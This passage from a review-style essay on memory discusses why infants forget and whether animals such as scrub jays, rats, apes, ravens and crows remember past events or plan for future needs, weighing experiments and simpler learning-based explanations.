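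A later explanation was that babies never form lasting memories of events because the hippocampus is too immature. The scans and the Berlin study count against a strong version of this idea, at least for children over a year old, but a weaker version is still plausible. *Learning to remember* reports that a network of brain areas overlapping with the one for episodic memory is incomplete in two-week-olds, when it appears to lack the hippocampus, and comes to resemble the adult network only at about two years. Poor connections between these areas might prevent memories from becoming permanent. *We remember little to nothing of early childhood* (McLain, 2026) reports that networks in the memory centre of young mice begin highly connected and become precise only later. The early network might store an event but have trouble keeping it separate from similar ones.

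Experiments on rodents have done the most to explain how early memories could form and then disappear. Infant mice, which are growing many new neurons, rarely remember a shock they got in a particular cage for more than a day. Scientific American describes an experiment in which a drug slowed this growth, and the young mice then remembered the shock for a week. Adult mice grow new neurons slowly, but exercise speeds up the growth, and adults that exercised after the shock remembered it less well. New neurons therefore probably cause some of the forgetting, perhaps by disrupting the connections that make up a memory.

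Immune cells in the brain called microglia also contribute to infant forgetting. Trinity College Dublin's *Blocking immune cells in the brain can prevent infant forgetting* (2026) reports that mice remember what they learned in infancy if researchers block these cells.

Researchers have brought back memories that mice seemed to have lost. They label the neurons that are active while an infant mouse learns about the shock, so that light can later switch them on. By adulthood the mouse no longer shows fear of the cage, but when the light comes on, it freezes, as a frightened mouse does. The Scientist's *Babies form memories* describes this as retrieving the memory. Yates notes that reminders can also restore some infant memories in rodents, without light.

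These experiments show that an early experience can leave a trace that lasts into adulthood even when the animal behaves as if it had forgotten. They show less about what the trace contains. A mouse may freeze because it expects a shock, and it could expect one without remembering the first.

In The Transmitter's *Infant memories* (2026), Paul Frankland, Sheena Josselyn and Turk-Browne argue that infantile amnesia is a failure to retrieve early memories naturally, not a failure to form them. Josselyn and Frankland had earlier proposed that the growth of new neurons causes the amnesia. The two ideas are compatible if the new neurons' connections leave a memory in place but cut it off from the sights and sounds that would normally bring it back.

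Nobody can switch on a person's infant memories with light, so the evidence that these memories survive is much weaker in humans. Turk-Browne is now testing whether children recognise videos filmed from their own point of view when they were babies. Scientific American mentions that a six-year-old can remember events from before her first birthday. If such reports are accurate, children lose some of these memories long after infancy. But a six-year-old may instead have heard the story from her parents or seen the photographs.

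Other explanations concern what the child can do with a memory. Mark Howe and Mary Courage proposed that children can't have memories of their own lives until they have a concept of themselves, which they acquire at about the age when they start to recognise themselves in mirrors. Before then, a child might remember an injection but not that it happened to *her*. But most children pass the mirror test by two, and most adults' earliest memories date from at least a year later. One possible answer is that children at first recognise only their present selves in mirrors, and later come to think of themselves as lasting through time.

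A related explanation is that children need language. Katherine Nelson and Judith Hudson argued that talking with parents about the past helps children store and recall events, partly because other people's words can then serve as reminders. Lukowski, Phung and Milojevich (2015) also describe the possibility that sights and sounds mainly trigger early memories, while words mainly trigger later ones. If so, the word "clinic" may be the wrong sort of reminder for a woman trying to recall what happened to her at a clinic as an infant.

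Rats and mice also forget what happened to them in infancy, though they never learn to talk and there is little reason to think they acquire a concept of themselves. Language and self-concept therefore can't explain why young mammals in general forget. They might still explain why the amnesia extends so late into human childhood, or why the memories that survive don't become part of a life story.

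### Putting early memories into words

Simcock and Hayne tested whether children can later describe events for which they had no words at the time. Two experimenters visited 80 children, aged 27, 33 or 39 months, at home with a device called the Magic Shrinking Machine. Each child pulled a lever to turn on some lights, took a toy from a case, put it into the machine and turned a handle, which made strange noises. The child then opened a door and found a smaller version of the toy. The experimenters came back the next day so the child could do it again.

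Parents went through a list of 23 relevant words, such as "ball" and "turn", and ticked the ones their child could already say. Six months or a year later, the experimenters returned but left the machine outside. They asked the child what she remembered, then asked her to pick out the toys and other objects from the game in photographs, and finally brought in the machine and asked her to work it.

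The children remembered far more than they said. On average they reproduced 64 per cent of the actions and recognised 54 per cent of the objects, but reported only 21 per cent of what they could have. By then they had learned most of the 23 words, yet no child described any part of the game with a word she hadn't been able to say when she played it. In the same tests, the children recognised 36 objects and performed 20 actions for which they had lacked the words when they first played.

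Simcock and Hayne concluded that children's verbal reports were "frozen in time". They suggested that if children can't translate early experiences into words, those experiences can't become part of their autobiographical memory.

This result would be more striking if the children had talked more. They often failed to mention things that they clearly remembered and had been able to name all along, so it is less surprising that they never used a newly learned word. All of them could also already speak a little when the event happened, so the study tests whether children can describe parts of an event that they couldn't name at the time, not whether they can describe events from before they spoke at all.

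Other researchers have had more positive results. Lukowski and colleagues cite several studies by Bauer which suggest that children can later talk about memories they formed without words. Simcock and Hayne had objected that in the earliest of these studies, the original objects were in front of the children during the test, so the children may have been describing what they saw. In *Fragile But Real*, Morris and Baker-Ward (2007) taught two-year-olds who didn't know any colour words to work a bubble machine, and later tested whether the children could use newly learned colour words to describe what they remembered. They concluded that children have this ability but that it is fragile.

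If they are right, language is not an absolute barrier. Even Simcock and Hayne's findings show that a memory can last without words, because children who couldn't describe parts of the game could still act them out a year later.

### An event, or an event in the past?

A single injection has certainly affected the girl who cries at the clinic. To represent it as past, she would have to think, in some form, that it happened before and isn't happening now. The tests of kicking, looking and searching don't require such a thought.

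A toddler in Berlin who goes straight to the right hiding place after six months might remember the day she found the object there. But on Hoerl and McCormack's account of temporal updating, she could instead have a model of the room in which the object's location depends on the context. Nothing has happened to change the model, so she acts on it. Her knowledge has lasted six months, but that doesn't make it knowledge of the past. People can find their way around a childhood home after 30 years without thinking of any particular day they spent there.

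Imitation is better evidence that toddlers remember events, because the child has to reproduce what someone did, not just remember where something is. She might have what Keven calls event memory, which doesn't connect an event with what came before and after it. Even so, she could pass the test by knowing only how to make a rattle. Mooney's two-year-olds also had to remember an order, which is one of the ways to represent *when* that Latham and colleagues distinguish. But they needed the order to play the game, and they could have known it only as a series of steps to follow. Campbell's child who knows that the story comes after the bath understands order in the same limited way.

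The brain scans can't show whether babies experience remembering, either. In adults, activity in the hippocampus helps to predict which experiences they will later remember. Similar activity in babies doesn't establish that they will later have similar experiences of remembering, because Yates and colleagues measured it when the babies *first* saw a picture, before there was anything to remember. It shows that the hippocampus helped to store the picture, not what it was like, if anything, to see the picture again. The recordings from Berlin were made during retrieval, but they distinguish right answers from wrong ones, and a child can give the right answer without thinking about the past.

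A better test would make the child use a fact that is no longer true. Suppose she sees a yellow duck in a red box and a green duck in a blue box. An adult puts both ducks in a bag, and she then discovers that the red box is full of honey. If she dislikes sticky toys and asks for the green duck, she has apparently worked out that the yellow one must be sticky because it was in the red box earlier. A child who had merely updated her model of the world would know only that both ducks were in the bag, and would have no reason to prefer either. She might fail for other reasons, such as not realising that the honey had been there all along. But if she succeeded, it would be hard to explain unless she had some representation of an earlier state of the world.

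The psychologist Josef Perner has suggested that children can't remember events *as experienced* until about four, when he thinks they come to understand that they know about an event because they saw it or took part in it. On this view, infantile amnesia lasts so long partly because young children don't yet understand where their memories come from. An adult might still have an image of the clinic from when she was one, but not recognise it as a memory. This would explain how children can remember so much and adults so little. But many adults remember something from when they were three, or even slightly younger, which is harder to reconcile with Perner's view.

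## Do animals remember past events, or only what those events taught them?

A dog that once had an injection at the vet's may pull back at the door a year later. It may remember the injection, or it may only have learned to dislike the place. The same is true of the girl who cries at the clinic, though she will eventually learn to talk. Zentall (2025), in *Episodic memory in animals?*, imagines asking a rat why it is about to press a lever. If the rat could answer, it might say that pressing the lever produces food, without remembering ever having pressed it. Experimenters therefore look for behaviour that depends on details of one particular event that a general lesson about levers or vets would not supply.

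### Worms and peanuts

In the best-known experiment of this kind, published in 1998, Nicola Clayton and Anthony Dickinson studied scrub jays, members of the crow family that hide food and come back for it later. Scrub jays prefer wax worms to peanuts, but the worms rot.

Each jay hid its food in an ice-cube tray full of sand, with Lego bricks around it so that every tray looked different. A clear cover closed one half of the tray while the bird stored either worms or peanuts in the other half. After 120 hours the bird stored the other food in the remaining half, and four hours later it could search both. The bird stored the worms first on some trials and the peanuts first on others, so by the time it searched, the worms had been in the tray for either 124 hours or four.

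The jays had different experiences of old worms. One group had found in earlier trials that worms were rotten after 124 hours. For a second group, the experimenters secretly replaced the old worms with fresh ones, so these birds never learned that worms spoil. A third group found that the old worms had disappeared, as if another animal had stolen them. Before the final test, the experimenters took out all the food and changed the sand, so that the birds could not see or smell where anything had been. They then recorded which half each bird searched first:

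| What the birds had learned about old worms | Worms 4 hours old | Worms 124 hours old |
|---|---|---|
| They rot | Four of five birds chose the worm half | All chose the peanut half |
| They stay fresh | All chose the worm half | All chose the worm half |
| They disappear | All chose the worm half | 71 per cent chose the worm half |

The second group is a control. If jays simply forgot worms sooner than peanuts, the birds whose worms stayed fresh should also have turned to the peanuts after 124 hours, and none did.

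Clayton and Dickinson concluded that the jays remembered what they had stored, where and when. Such memory met Tulving's 1972 definition of episodic memory, but they called it "episodic-like" because, as they acknowledged, an animal without language has no obvious way to show autonoetic consciousness, the awareness of re-experiencing one's own past.

The first group's choices have a simpler explanation. In the final test, these birds could always do well by searching whichever half they had filled more recently, without knowing how long ago that was. According to *Time in mind*, a 2026 review, later studies established that jays do not rely on how familiar each tray is. Jays can also learn when to return for food that ripens as accurately as for food that rots, which is hard to explain if they are just forgetting where they put things.

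A recent attempt to repeat the result was less clear. In *Revisiting episodic-like memory in scrub jays*, Worsfold, Clayton and Cheke (2025) let jays store worms and pine nuts in quick succession, so that neither was noticeably newer. The birds searched for the food after 4 or 76 hours, with two extra trays available where they had stored nothing. Only four of the 11 birds completed the experiment. After four hours, all four went first to the worms. After 76 hours, one went first to the nuts, one to the worms and two to the extra trays. Over the whole 20-minute search, the birds looked most often in the nut tray after the long delay, but with so few birds the change could easily be due to chance. Four birds are too few to overturn the 1998 result, but their first choices after 76 hours suggest that they had forgotten where the food was more than that they remembered how old the worms were.

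### Telling how old a memory is

Rats have passed a similar test. They explored a maze with eight arms and found chocolate at the end of one arm and ordinary food at the end of others. In one version, the chocolate arm had chocolate again if the rat returned after six hours but not after one. Rats learned to go back to that arm more often after the longer delay.

Roberts and colleagues, quoted in Bownds (2008), suggested that animals in such tests might be relying on the strength of a fading memory trace. If memories fade at a fairly steady rate, a faint memory is probably an old one. A rat could learn to return to the chocolate arm when its memory of the arm was faint enough.

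People apparently judge time in this way too. *Measuring episodic memory and mental time travel*, by Collaro, Barton and colleagues, describes an experiment in which people looked at two arrangements of objects on a screen without being told to memorise them. Some were later asked whether an object had been in a certain position in the first arrangement or the second. They did better than chance even when they said they just *knew* the answer and could not recall seeing the object. Others were asked which background had been behind the object, and they beat chance only when they said they *remembered* seeing it. So a person can pass a what-where-when test without remembering the event in Tulving's sense, and presumably a jay can too.

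Some researchers have therefore tested memory for *which* occasion something happened on, instead of when. In one test, a rat explores a box with plain walls, with one object on the left and another on the right. It then explores the box with a checked lining and the objects swapped. When the plain walls return with two copies of one of the objects, the rat spends more time at the copy on the side where the other object used to be in the plain box. The object, the positions and the walls are all familiar, so the rat must be sensitive to their combination. But it may be reacting to an unfamiliar combination without recalling its earlier visit, as a baby may look at a new picture without recalling the old one. The results from people are some evidence against this explanation, but only if rats solve the problem as people do.

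Crystal's *Animal Models of Episodic Memory* describes another method, which Zhou and Crystal used in 2009, for ruling out fading memory traces as the explanation. For some rats the chocolate arm of the maze refilled if they had found the chocolate in the morning, and for others if they had found it in the afternoon. At first, Zhou and Crystal returned the rats to the maze about two minutes after the first visit, whether or not the chocolate was going to refill, so the memory of it was equally fresh in both cases. The rats learned to go back to the chocolate arm when it was going to refill.

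The rats could have done this by noticing how long the lights had been on, so the experimenters turned the lights on six hours early. The rats still treated a morning session as a morning session. The experimenters then checked whether the rats were using the time of the first visit or the second. They lengthened the delay between visits to seven hours, so that rats that found chocolate in the morning returned at 2 p.m. Then they let the rats find chocolate at 1 p.m., as in a normal afternoon session, and tested them at 2 p.m. The rats behaved as they usually did after finding chocolate in the afternoon.

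Trace strength cannot easily explain these results. But morning comes every day, so the rats need only what Campbell calls phase time. They may not even have thought back to the morning. A rat that finds chocolate at the right time of day could decide right then to return to that arm, and at the test just carry out its plan.

### Knowing where the food is

Hoerl and McCormack's updating system is another way an animal could succeed without remembering. Zentall describes a chimpanzee, trained to use symbols, who watched someone hide food outside her enclosure. When a different caretaker arrived later, she pointed to the symbol for the food and then towards the place. She may have remembered seeing the food hidden, but she could have done the same if she had added the food to her model of her surroundings and never thought about how it got there.

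This also seems to be the simplest explanation of some results with other apes. Martin-Ordas (2020), in *It is about time*, reports that chimpanzees, bonobos and orangutans chose frozen juice, which they preferred, five minutes after seeing someone hide it. After an hour, when the juice would have melted, they chose grapes. In a second experiment, the apes saw someone hide juice and a grape at one table, then do the same at another table an hour later. Five minutes after that, they tended to choose the grape from the first table and the juice from the second.

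Clayton and colleagues take this ability to keep similar events apart as a sign that an animal has combined what, where and when in a single memory. But a system that updates its record of each place and keeps a timer for it could produce the same choices, if the juice at one table had "expired" and the juice at the other had not. Another team found no what-where-when memory in apes.

Apes' memories can last much longer than an hour. In 2013, Martin-Ordas and colleagues reported that chimpanzees and orangutans could find hidden tools when an experimenter recreated a situation they had last encountered three years earlier. The long delay does not show whether the apes remembered the earlier events or only knew what those events had taught them. Like the toddlers in Berlin, they could have relied on an old, unchanged model of the place.

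Another experiment on jays is harder to explain with the updating account. The birds stored food that spoils and then, before they could go back for it, learned that such food spoils sooner than they had thought. Davies and Clayton (2024), in *Is episodic-like memory like episodic memory?*, report that the jays used the new information when they searched. This experiment is very close to the test suggested earlier for the bird with worms in a log. The result favours a record of elapsed time over a timer set when the bird stored the food.

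An animal can keep track of how long ago something happened without reliving it, as a computational model of food-storing birds shows. The model, published in 2023 by Johanni Brea, Clayton and Wulfram Gerstner, stores associations between foods and places in a network from which the age of each memory can also be computed. It learns from reward which foods are worth looking for after a given time. It reproduces the results of many experiments on these birds without any mental time travel. But it does so by keeping information about what, where and how long ago, which supports Clayton and Dickinson's description of the *content* of the jays' memory. It also learns only about storing and finding food, so it doesn't explain how an animal could remember a detail that had never mattered to it.

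### Unexpected questions

An animal that has had many similar trials knows what kind of test is coming, so it can prepare an answer during the event and forget the event itself. Zentall compares this with asking a student what she had for dinner last night. If she answers "pizza" because she always has pizza on Mondays, she doesn't need to remember the meal. If she had no routine and no reason to expect the question, she will probably have to think back. Researchers have tried to give animals unexpected tests that they can't answer from routine.

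Zentall describes one such experiment, W. S. Maki's 1979 study of pigeons. Maki taught each bird to choose a red light if it had just eaten and a green one if it had not. Separately, the birds learned that pecking at vertical lines produced food and pecking at horizontal lines did not. On test trials, the red and green lights unexpectedly came on after the lines and their outcome. The pigeons chose correctly on over 66 per cent of these trials, and on over 80 per cent when the outcome was the reverse of what normally followed the lines.

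The last result shows that the pigeons were not just responding to the lines. But the lights came on immediately, so a pigeon that had just eaten might have chosen red because of how its mouth or stomach felt at that moment. Zentall is right that a memory need not be old to be episodic, and gives the example of someone who retraces her last few steps to find her keys. Still, such a short interval makes it harder to tell whether the animal has to think back at all.

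Zhou, Hohmann and Crystal tried something similar with rats in 2012. The rats learned to turn one way in a T-shaped maze if they had just found food and the other way if they had not. They also foraged in other arms of the maze, where they had never been tested on whether they had found food. When the experimenters unexpectedly moved them from foraging to the T, most turned the correct way. *Neuroscientist's Behavioral Toolbox for Studying Episodic-Like Memory* points out that the delay was again brief. However, the rats probably weren't just relying on how they felt. When the researchers used a drug to temporarily shut down part of the hippocampus, the rats could no longer choose correctly in the unexpected test, though they still could when they expected it. If a full stomach had been enough to guide them in both tests, the drug should not have affected only one.

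Other animals have passed tests of this kind. Davies and Clayton mention dogs that recalled which action a person had performed, and Eurasian jays that recalled visual markers at hiding places they had not made. Bottlenose dolphins recalled where something had happened and which person had been there, though nobody had trained them to pay attention to either.

The most demanding unexpected question so far concerns the order of odours. In *Replay of incidentally encoded episodic memories in the rat*, Sheridan, Lang and colleagues gave rats lists of four to 11 odours, each followed by a choice between two odours from the list. The rats learned to pick the one that had been third from last. They could not tell when a list was about to end, so they could not identify the right odour while they were smelling it. On other days, the same rats looked for food under unscented lids in an eight-armed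 maze.

On one occasion, the lids in the maze were scented. After visiting four arms, the rats unexpectedly had to choose between two of the odours they had met. All nine chose the one that had been third from last. Guessing would produce this result about once in 500 times. In a second experiment, all eight rats chose correctly after a 15-minute delay.

It is less certain that the rats had treated the odours in the maze as unimportant. They had practised a lot with lists of odours and might have developed a habit of keeping track of any odours they met. To check this, the researchers gave seven rats one list in the usual place and then another in an unfamiliar place, and let them choose between the third-last odour of each. All seven chose the odour from the usual place. The researchers took this as evidence that rats don't automatically prepare for a test whenever they smell something.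 But they also suggested that the rats may have remembered the second list and ignored it because the test belonged with the usual place. If so, the rats may have kept track of the odours in the maze out of habit. Sheridan, Bonner and Crystal's *Replay of incidentally encoded novel odors in the rat* (2024) later reported that rats also answered correctly with odours they had never smelled before. This makes it less likely that familiar odours had reminded the rats of their training, though a habit of keeping track could extend to new odours.

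Even if it was a habit, the rats still had to remember the order of the odours after meeting them in that order only once. The main alternative is again that they may have judged by the strength of their memory traces, since the third-last odour will usually have left a weaker trace than the last and a stronger one than the first. Crystal's laboratory had already tested this by making some odours stronger or weaker, and the rats still chose by position.

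Indiana University's *What do rats remember?* (January 2026) makes trace strength an even less convincing explanation. Rats met one list of odours in one place and a second list in another, then had to pick the third-last odour from whichever list the experimenters were testing. In one experiment, the same two odours appeared in both lists, and an odour that was third from last in one list had a different position in the other, so the rats could not choose by overall familiarity. In the last experiment, the researchers moved the rats back and forth between the two places, interrupting each list with a 30-minute break. The rats still chose correctly. They knew that a test was coming, so the question was not unexpected, but they could not have planned during the lists which odour to choose, because they did not yet know which would be third from last.

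### Remembering how one found out

When people remember an event, they can often say how they know about it. A woman may remember seeing that a shop was closed rather than hearing it from a neighbour. Psychologists call this source memory, and a few experiments have looked for it in animals.

According to Davies and Clayton, rats can distinguish information they got for themselves from information an experimenter gave them. Macaques can report the context in which they encountered an item, but they get worse at this over time, even when they still recognise the item. Cuttlefish can report whether they learned about food by sight or by smell.

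The cuttlefish result is perhaps the most surprising, because cuttlefish are only distantly related to us and have no hippocampus. They rely on a different structure, the vertical lobe, for learning and memory. Old cuttlefish also do as well as younger ones on a what-where-when test, whereas episodic memory in people declines early in old age. Cuttlefish may therefore use quite different processes from ours to pass these tests.

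Source memory in a cuttlefish need not involve a thought about its own experience, such as "I saw it." The sight and smell of a prawn are different stimuli, and an animal could learn to respond to a lasting trace of one or the other without representing itself as having seen or smelled anything. Rosenthal's argument about the infant who connects her mother's face with her voice faced the same difficulty.

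### Replay in the hippocampus

Some neurons in a rat's hippocampus, called place cells, fire mainly when the rat is in a particular spot. As the rat runs along a track, they fire in a sequence that corresponds to its route. Brain recordings show that the same sequence can occur again when the rat pauses or sleeps, often during brief bursts of activity called sharp-wave ripples. Neuroscientists call this replay, and it may seem to be more direct evidence that rats remember past events.

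In one experiment, rats received a mild shock in part of a track. When they later approached that part, their place cells fired in sequence, from those for their current location to those for where the shock had been, and the rats turned back before reaching it. This suggests that replay carries information from a single past event and that rats may use it to decide what to do.

One objection to interpreting replay as a rat going back over its day is that the sequences typically run about ten times as fast as the rat moved, whereas a person usually seems to relive an event at roughly its original speed. But Davies and Clayton cite newer work in which replay often runs at real-world speeds, so this objection is not decisive.

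A more serious problem is that the same kind of sequence can represent different things. Redshaw notes that replay often follows routes that the rat could have taken but did not. A sequence of place cells for the left arm of a maze might correspond to where the rat went, where it might have gone or where it could go next, and the order of firing does not show which. Replay may also do no more than strengthen memories. Sharp-wave ripples accompany remembering in people, but people can say what they are remembering. Sheridan and colleagues describe their rats as replaying a list of odours, but do not claim that the rats use hippocampal replay to search it.

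### Order, the past and experience

Crystal thinks that researchers should study what animals' memories contain and leave aside what remembering is like. *Episodic memory in nonhumans* proposes going further and using episodic memory in rats to study the evolution of consciousness, by asking what consciousness does and whether animals can do it. This works only if that function requires experience, and results from people give reason to doubt that it does. People can pass a what-where-when test by just knowing the answer. Davies and Clayton add that people sometimes fail these tests, that doing well on one does not guarantee doing well on another, and that memory for perceptual details does not always come with a feeling of remembering.

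The rats' memory for odours is the best evidence that an animal can retrieve the details of a particular sequence of events, including their order and where they happened. An animal that only kept track of where food is now would not have this information. In Keven's terms, the rats seem to have more than isolated event memories, because they can relate one event to the next.

It is still unclear whether the rats represent the odours as past. Anyone who knows the alphabet can work out that X is the third letter from the end without thinking of X as something that happened. Similarly, a rat might search a list of odours in its memory without taking the list to be a record of its walk through the maze. The alphabet takes many repetitions to learn, whereas the rats had met their odours in that order only once, so their list certainly came from a single event. But as with the bird's image of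 worms going into the log, this does not show that the rats take the list to be about that event.

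## Do animals plan for a future that differs from their present?

The woman with the toothache isn't hungry after lunch on Thursday, but she buys soup for Friday evening, when she will be hungry and her jaw will be too sore for chewing. She knows it will be sore because she remembers her last visit to the dentist. Zentall suggests that memory for particular events may be useful because it helps an animal prepare for an uncertain future. If so, we might expect a rat or a jay that remembers events to look ahead as well.

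The *Bischof-Köhler hypothesis*, which Suddendorf and Corballis brought into the debate about mental time travel in 1997, is that nonhuman animals can't act for a need they don't have at the time. On this view, a hungry wolf may hunt all day, but a full wolf can do nothing about tomorrow's hunger because it can't anticipate being hungry. *Route-planning and the comparative study of future-thinking* (Thom and Clayton, 2015) explains why researchers have treated acting for a future need as the standard test of future thinking. Someone who imagines being in a future situation should also feel some of the hunger or thirst that goes with it, and that feeling can affect what she does now.

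Tulving based another test on an Estonian story. A girl dreams that she is at a party where the guests are eating chocolate pudding, but she can't have any because she has no spoon. The next night she takes a spoon to bed. In an animal version of this *spoon test*, the animal meets a problem in one place. Later, somewhere else, it can pick up a tool to use when it returns. Tulving wanted the animal to act for a future need, with nothing in its present situation to prompt it. But most spoon tests use food that the animal probably wants already, so passing one does not necessarily refute the Bischof-Köhler hypothesis.

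### Four ways to prepare

An animal can prepare for the future by instinct. Scrub jays have an inborn urge to hide things, and if they have no suitable food they hide stones, which are useless to them.

Behavior that prepares for the future can also follow a learned routine. William James wrote of absent-minded people who go upstairs to dress for dinner and end up in bed, because taking off one garment usually leads to taking off the next. Each step prepares for the next, but they are not thinking ahead.

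An animal may plan for a need it has now. Thom and Clayton discuss five wild female chimpanzees that researchers followed for 275 days. The chimpanzees took account of competition from other species for their breakfast fruit when they set off in the morning. This may have required real planning, but they were probably already hungry on the way.

Only planning for a need the animal does not yet have, as the woman does when she buys soup, would refute the Bischof-Köhler hypothesis. A single act can involve both instinct and planning. For example, a jay may hide food by instinct but plan where to hide it. Experimenters therefore mostly study what an animal stores or saves, and where, rather than whether it stores anything.

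### Saving tools

In 2006, Nicholas Mulcahy and Josep Call gave a spoon test to orangutans and bonobos. The apes first learned to get a reward by putting a tube into an apparatus, or by using a hook to reach a bottle. The experimenters then blocked access to the reward and let each ape choose between the useful tool and three useless objects. The ape went to a waiting room while the experimenters cleared away whatever it had left behind. It could come back an hour later, or 14 hours later in another version, and get the reward if it had the right tool. The apes chose that tool more often than the one time in four expected from guessing.

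Suddendorf and his colleagues, according to Martin-Ordas, objected that the apes may have wanted the reward the whole time and so were acting for a present need. The apes could also have learned over repeated trials to associate the tool with food. Mulcahy and Call had tried to rule this out by testing apes that were new to the experiment, which were rewarded for bringing back the hook but did not have to use it. These apes brought it back on only two of 16 occasions, although doing so led to food as before. But some of them never attempted the problem, so the comparison is hard to interpret.

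Mathias and Helena Osvath answered some of these objections in 2008. Their chimpanzees and orangutans passed up a small treat to take a tool that would get them a larger one later. The apes also chose suitable tools they had never seen before. Martin-Ordas thinks association alone can hardly explain the choice of unfamiliar tools, since these had no history of reward. The apes may still have recognised what the tools were good for without thinking about when they would use them.

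Can Kabadayi and Mathias Osvath reported in 2017 that ravens could do much the same. The ravens learned to drop a stone into an apparatus to get food and to trade a bottle cap for food with a person. They then had to pick the stone or cap from among several useless objects, 15 minutes or 17 hours before they could use it. They usually did, even when the alternatives included a piece of dog kibble they could eat at once.

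Redshaw, Alex Taylor and Suddendorf objected that the stone and the cap were the only objects on offer that had repeatedly led to good food. A raven might therefore choose them because they had become valuable in themselves, much as a person might pick up a coin without planning to buy anything.

### Learning without looking ahead

Lind (2018), in *What can associative learning do for planning?*, tested this kind of explanation by simulating the ape and raven experiments. The simulated animals learn by correcting errors, as in temporal-difference learning. They learn one value for each situation and another for each action they can take in it. For the raven with the bottle cap, and leaving out a small cost for effort, the rule is:

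Δw(person) = 0.2 × [6 − w(person)]

Δv(take cap) = 0.2 × [w(person) − v(take cap)]

Here 6 is the value of the good food, *w* is the learned value of being with the person who exchanges caps, and *v* is the learned value of picking up a cap. Each experience closes a fifth of the gap. If *w* starts at 0, the first exchange raises it to 1.2 and the second to 2.16. As *w* rises, *v* rises too, because picking up a cap leads to being with the person. After 35 practice trials with the caps, the number the real ravens had, both values are close to 6.

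Lind gave the kibble a value of 2. In the simulation, the odds of choosing one thing over another depend on the exponential of the difference between their values. If taking the cap is worth 6 and taking the kibble 2, the odds are e⁴ to 1, or about 55 to 1, in favour of the cap. The simulated raven therefore appears to control itself for the sake of a later reward, but it doesn't represent that reward when it chooses.

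The simulations also reproduced differences between the experiments. For example, the ravens did better than the apes, apparently because they had more practice and had already learned that the other objects were useless. Both species also continued to get rewards for correct choices during the tests, so they could keep learning. But the simulated ravens did worse with the stone than the real ones did. Lind suggests that the real birds benefited from years of handling objects. This is plausible, but we could explain away almost any failure of the simulation in this way.

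Lind's results show that choosing the cap doesn't require foresight, but they don't show that the ravens had none. They also make it hard to accept Osvath and Kabadayi's definition of flexible planning, because the simulated raven meets it. Under that definition, an animal plans if it makes choices for a future that it can't yet perceive, in matters where instinct doesn't already guide it. Lind adds that AI programs have used this general kind of learning to beat people at chess and Go, so researchers should not dismiss it as too simple to produce flexible behaviour.

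### The right tool for the coming task

Researchers can answer the objection about valuable objects by offering an animal several tools that have all earned it food, only one of which will help with the problem ahead. Boeckle, Schiestl and colleagues (2020) did this with wild-caught crows in *New Caledonian crows plan for specific future tool use*. The team included both Clayton, who had argued that animals plan, and Suddendorf, who had argued that the evidence was weak. They published the experiment's plan in advance.

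The crows learned to use a stick to get meat out of a tube, a stone to collapse a platform in a box, and a hook to operate a food dispenser. The experimenters then used the tube to teach them a sequence of events. A crow looked at the baited tube for a minute and moved to the next compartment, where it could not see the tube. Five minutes later it could choose the stick, the stone, the hook, a ball or a small piece of apple. Ten minutes after that, it could go back to the tube. On some trials the tube held only apple and the crow could choose meat instead of a tool, so it had to learn that the stick was not always the best choice.

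Four of nine crows completed the training. In the test, they saw either the platform box or the dispenser, neither of which had been part of this sequence before. If they had chosen whatever had earned them the most food in the sequence, they would have taken the stick. Instead, one crow chose the right tool on nine of ten trials, and two others did so on seven. The fourth was right on three, which is consistent with guessing among five objects.

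The crows never chose the ball or the apple, so they may have been guessing among only three tools. Boeckle and colleagues recalculated the odds on that assumption, and the three successful crows still did better than chance. The researchers also found no sign that the crows improved during the test. With so few birds, we can't say how common this ability is, but the objection that the crows chose whatever had the best history of reward no longer holds.

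Latham and colleagues argue that this kind of choice requires an animal to represent an outcome as future and as depending on what it does now. But the crow may simply remember that the platform box is next door and have learned that stones go with platform boxes. It would then need to represent only what is next door *now*, which Hoerl and McCormack's updating system can do. Boeckle and colleagues suggest also letting the crow see the experimenters remove the box before it chooses a tool. This would show whether the crow had only linked the stone with the sight of the box, but it would not rule out updating, because the crow could delete the box from its model of the present.

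In an earlier experiment, Gruber, Schiestl and colleagues (2019, *New Caledonian Crows Use Mental Representations to Solve Metatool Problems*) gave crows problems that required using one tool to get another. The crows succeeded even though they could not see one stage from the next. They must have kept something in mind about places out of sight, but this too could have been a model of the present.

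Bonobos also bring tools with them when nobody has trained them to. In *Bonobos innovate, plan, and transmit tool use*, Zanutto, Funkhouser and colleagues (2026) gave two groups at a sanctuary in the Democratic Republic of Congo a log with food in its holes, placed in their forest enclosures. Of 48 bonobos, 28 arrived at the log at least once with a tool or something that could serve as one, and there were 94 such arrivals in total. The researchers regard this as evidence of planning.

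Some of the bonobos may have been planning, but the count probably includes some that were not. An adult female, Ndjili, brought suitable material on the first day, before anyone in her group had used a tool at the log, but didn't make a tool out of it. Bonobos at the sanctuary often drag branches about for other reasons. The arrivals became more frequent as the experiment went on, which fits either planning or a new routine. Even a bonobo that deliberately carried a stick to the log may have already wanted the food when it picked up the stick.

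### Storing breakfast

The jay experiments addressed future needs more directly. In 2007, Caroline Raby and her colleagues put scrub jays in one of two compartments on each of six mornings. The birds always got breakfast in one compartment and went without food for two hours in the other. They could eat freely for the rest of the day. Until the test, the food was powdered so that they couldn't store it. One evening, the experimenters unexpectedly gave them whole nuts and let them use both compartments. *Time in mind* reports that the eight jays, though already full, stored an average of about 16 items in the compartment without breakfast and about five in the other.

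In a second experiment, both compartments provided breakfast, but one always had peanuts and the other always had kibble. When the jays could store both foods, they tended to put each in the compartment where they had not been getting it.

The jays could store food only once in each experiment, so they couldn't have learned from the results of earlier storing. But Sara Shettleworth proposed a simpler explanation, which Amodio, Brea and colleagues (2021) discuss in *Testing two competing hypotheses for Eurasian jays’ caching for the future*. Jays may tend to store a food in places where they haven't found it before. Spreading each food around would protect it from thieves that raid only one place. Wild American crows do something similar when they carry walnuts up to two kilometres from the tree before hiding them. A jay with this tendency would store more in the compartment without breakfast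 even if it never thought about the next morning.

*Computational models of episodic-like memory in food-caching birds* (Brea, Clayton and Gerstner, 2023) suggests another explanation. When a simulated bird is hungry for a food in a certain place, it becomes slightly more inclined to store that food there. A bird that has gone without breakfast in one compartment will then store more food there, and a bird that has had only peanuts in a compartment may come to store kibble there. The stored food prepares the bird for hunger the next day, but the bird stores it there only because it was hungry there before. If mornings are always alike, natural selection could favour this tendency even in a bird that has no idea of tomorrow.

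### Storing what one will want later

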